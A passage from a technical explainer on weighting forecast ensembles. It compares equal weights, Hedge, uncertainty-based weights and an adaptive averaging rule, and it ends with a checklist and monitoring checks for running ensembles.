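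The theory assumes that the same model stays best throughout. If the leader changes, follow the leader has the same slow recovery as Hedge.

### Weights from the models' own uncertainty

Weights can also adapt without using past losses. Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science*, predicted how far the magnet coils of the DIII-D fusion machine in San Diego bend during each experiment. They kept training five copies of one neural network, each on a different window of the last 1, 5, 20, 40 or 200 experiments (200 is about a week of data). Each network also estimated its prediction's uncertainty as a variance, and the ensemble weighted the prediction by the inverse of that variance.

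A single network that kept training had an error 80% lower than one that never retrained. Compared with the network that kept training, the plain ensemble lowered the error by about 6% and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble lowered it by about 10%. The weights therefore reduced the error by roughly 4% relative to the plain ensemble, less than the gain from averaging and far less than the gain from retraining.

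These weights can change before any outcome arrives, which is useful right after a shift, but they depend on accurate uncertainty estimates. Suppose two models have independent errors with variance 1, and the estimated standard deviation for one of them is half its true value. That model gets a weight of 0.8, and the ensemble's variance is 0.68 instead of the 0.5 that equal weights would give. To limit this problem, the team recalibrated the uncertainty estimates after every training session.

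### A rule that is never worse than equal weights

*Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a weighting rule can gain when the models differ and lose nothing when they don't. Each of n models has an unknown true score between 0 and 1, such as its accuracy. The operator sees one independent, noisy but unbiased observation of each score, and chooses weights to make the weighted average of the true scores high.

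The rule works as follows:

1. For each model, toss a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the model's observed score.
2. Choose at random among the models with heads, or among all of them if there are none.
3. Use each model's chance of being chosen as its weight.

The operator calculates these chances directly, without tossing coins. With two models, A's weight simplifies to ½ + (y_A − y_B)/2, where y_A and y_B are the observed scores. If the true scores are 0.9 and 0.6, A's weight averages 0.65, and the expected score is 0.795, compared with 0.75 with equal weights.

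For any number of models n, the gain over equal weights is at least n/(n − 1) times the variance of the true scores, so it is never negative. No other weighting rule does at least as well in every case and better in some.

The drawback is that the expected weights depend only on the true scores, so they don't sharpen as evidence accumulates. After thousands of rounds in the example, A would still have a weight of about 0.65, whereas Hedge would put nearly all the weight on A. In the running example, with the latest losses in place of scores, the rule would lose 36.1 in total, compared with 40 for equal weights and 32.1 for smoothed losses with α = 0.9 and η = 0.5.

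A single step of exponential weights doesn't have this guarantee. Bhaskara and colleagues found that for any η, there are models and starting weights for which the step does worse than leaving the weights alone. Suppose model A starts with weight 0.9, model B starts with 0.1, and η is 1. If only A succeeds, its weight rises to 0.96, but if only B succeeds, A's weight falls to 0.77. With true accuracies of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, one step lowers A's expected weight by about 0.008, even though A is the better model. When two models start with equal weights, the moves up and down are the same size, so the step no longer lowers the better model's expected weight.

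The guarantee has three conditions that matter for a stream:

- The observations must be independent. If later scores can depend on earlier observations, any rule that beats equal weights in some cases must lose to them in others.
- The operator has to choose one benchmark. No rule can be sure of matching two different sets of fixed weights at once.
- The models' true scores must be the same when the weights apply as when the operator observed them, so the guarantee does not cover a shift in between.

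The theory also applies to the average score of the models, not the score of their combined forecast. For squared error, even this rule can therefore do worse than equal weights, because it may move weight between equally accurate forecasts and lose some of the benefit of averaging.

### A checklist

Adaptive weights are likely to beat equal weights if four conditions hold:

1. The gap between the models is large relative to the noise. Let c be the average difference in loss per round and s the standard deviation of that difference. Smoothing reduces the noise to s·√((1 − α)/(1 + α)). If c is twice as large as this, the smoothed losses rank the two models correctly about 98% of the time. If the two are equal, they do so 84% of the time.
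2. The lead lasts longer than the memory length. Because the crossover takes about 0.7 memory lengths, a model whose advantage lasts only one memory length holds the lead for less than a third of that time.
3. The errors are not nearly identical. For two equally accurate models with error variance 1 and correlation ρ, moving from equal weights to a single model changes the variance by (1 − ρ)/2. That is 0.285 at a correlation of 0.43 but only 0.015 at 0.97, so the weights hardly matter in the second case. MELO, for example, gained almost nothing when the correlation was that high.
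4. Outcomes arrive in time. The delay adds to the crossover time, and the sum has to be short compared with how long a lead lasts. The outcomes also have to be the ones by which users will judge the forecast.

The professional forecasters do not meet most of these conditions. Their error variances are similar, so the gap is small, and their errors are strongly correlated. Forty rounds also take ten years, during which the economy and the forecasters' methods may change. Equal weights are the sensible choice here, perhaps after dropping a few forecasters who nearly duplicate others.

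The European electricity forecasts do much better on the checklist. The learning correction's error was 57% lower than the published forecast's in Hungary and 85% higher in Denmark, so a weighting rule could quickly detect whether the correction helped. The lead also lasted in Hungary, where the learning correction held about 98% of the weight on average over the test. The members' errors clearly differed, even though all three started from the same published forecast. The outcomes are the weak point, because the figures that arrive within a day are provisional, and learning from them made the forecasts for Italy worse when measured against the settled figures. The checklist therefore favours adaptive weights that learn from settled outcomes, which improved the forecasts in all seven zones.

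### Checks while the ensemble is running

The conditions that favor adaptive weights at launch may not last. An operator with full feedback can score two simple alternatives with almost no extra computation: equal weights, and the model with the lowest smoothed loss. If equal weights do better than the adaptive weights, the adaptive weights are probably reacting to noise or changing too late. If the model with the lowest smoothed loss does better, the adaptive weights may be too even, or their floor too high.

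If the ensemble's loss in such a comparison is lower by d per round on average and the difference has a standard deviation of s, the operator needs about (2s/d)² independent rounds to distinguish the advantage from chance. With d = 0.01 and s = 0.1, that is 400 rounds. Forecasts for several steps ahead need more rounds because the outcomes of neighbouring rounds overlap.

The operator can also add the equal-weight forecast to the pool as another model. If this forecast starts with weight p, Hedge's regret against it is at most ln(1/p)/η + ηT/8. A starting weight of one half reduces the first term to 0.69/η, compared with 2.4/η when 11 models start with equal weights. This tightens the guarantee against equal weights but slightly loosens it against each of the other models.

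To monitor collapse, the operator can track the entropy of the weights, H = −Σ w_i · ln w_i. The quantity e^H is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of models. Four equal weights give 4, and weights of 0.98, 0.0066, 0.0066 and 0.0066 give about 1.1. A low value can be fine, since Ballarin and colleagues got good results from a rule that almost always gives 1. It is a warning when equal weights are also outperforming the adaptive ones.

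It is also useful to count how often the leader changes. De Rooij and colleagues proved that the regret of follow-the-leader is at most the number of leader changes multiplied by the largest gap in loss between any two models in one round. If the leader changes only a few times over hundreds of rounds, a high sensitivity is fairly safe. Frequent changes suggest that the models are about equally good or that the memory is too short, and more even weights are better in both cases.

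Finally, the operator should measure the correlation between the models' errors over recent rounds as well as over the whole record. If a shift like the French lockdown gives all the models the same error, the ensemble needs a correction for that error or a new model.
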